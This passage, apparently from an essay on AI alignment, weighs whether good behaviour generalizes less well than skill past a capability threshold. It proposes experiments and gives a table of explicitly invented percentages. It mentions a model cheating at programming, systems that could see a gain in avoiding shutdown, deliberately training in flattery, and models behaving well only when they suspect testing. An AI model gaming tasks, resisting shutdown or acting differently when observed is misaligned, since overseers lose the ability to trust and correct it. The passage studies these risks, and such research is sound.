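If narrow peaks are enough, the threshold clause matters much less. The claim could then be made field by field: where a system's skills carry far beyond its training, its good behaviour carries less far. Programming would already qualify, and blind spots in vision would be irrelevant to the claim about programming. This version could be tested against evidence from today's models. Mythos 5's attacks would count in its favour, but a defender could no longer set aside Opus 5.5's clean record or the health conversations that made OpenAI's model cheat less at programming.

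It would also be a weaker claim. Soares expects alignment to fail because a system becomes able to recognize what it could gain by avoiding shutdown, and a specialized system might never recognize this.

### Predictions that would separate the positions

The main positions agree about most of what current models do, so only fairly specific predictions will separate them. A good start would be to fix the threshold, and Kirgis and colleagues' method could be used to do this for Byrnes's version. Researchers could collect 20 unpublished papers from several fields and give agents a month on each paper's question, with no human help. A system would be past the threshold if the original authors would accept at least half of its papers, and if its work in the fourth week is clearly better than in the first because it has built on what it learned. These numbers are arbitrary, but choosing them in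 advance would stop people from moving the threshold later.

Once the line is fixed, researchers could measure how much of its skill and how much of its good conduct each new model retains on unfamiliar work. The results below are invented percentages for four successive models, only the last of which has passed the threshold.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill retained | 60 | 70 | 80 | 95 |
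| Conduct retained, if both have one cause | 50 | 60 | 70 | 85 |
| Conduct retained, if better generalizers are harder to align | 80 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Conduct retained, if Soares is right | 50 | 60 | 70 | 20 |

Sutskever's suggestion that skills and values fail for the same reason predicts the results in the second row, and the worry that friendliness depends on poor generalization predicts those in the third. The first three models are enough to distinguish these two views. They can't distinguish Sutskever's suggestion from Soares's claim, because Soares says little about what happens below the threshold, and almost any results there would be compatible with his claim. The two predict different results only for the fourth model, so it matters to agree on the threshold before anyone builds that model.

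Byrnes's account allows an earlier test. He thinks a model's good behaviour lasts while people choose which of its ideas to keep, but may not when the model chooses for itself. Researchers could run the same model on the same long project twice, once with a person choosing and once with the model choosing. If Byrnes is right, the model should behave worse without a person choosing, and the difference should grow over time. If it still behaved equally well in both versions after months of real discoveries, that would be evidence against him. Models that improve over ten plays of a game may be barely capable enough for this test.

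Bushnaq's argument about repair is even easier to test. Researchers could train a model to start logarithms with the digit 2 and to flatter people in one case out of twenty. They could then let it work with ordinary tools and retrain it on its own corrected output, without any grader. Bushnaq would expect the model to lose the mistake about logarithms but keep the flattery or change it unpredictably. If both faults regularly disappeared at about the same rate, that would seriously weaken one of the best arguments for the thesis. If neither disappeared, the model would be below Bushnaq's threshold.

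Reed's view that models get good at what they practise can be tested separately. If it is right, scores over the next few generations of models should rise quickly in fields for which developers build practice tasks and hardly at all in fields they ignore. A large rise in the ignored fields would suggest that the general skill Soares expects is developing.

A model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, so researchers would also have to report how often each model voiced that suspicion and compare test results with records of ordinary use. A system that clearly passed the agreed threshold, worked unsupervised for months, and kept both its skill and its good conduct would be a counterexample to the thesis, even with the clause included.
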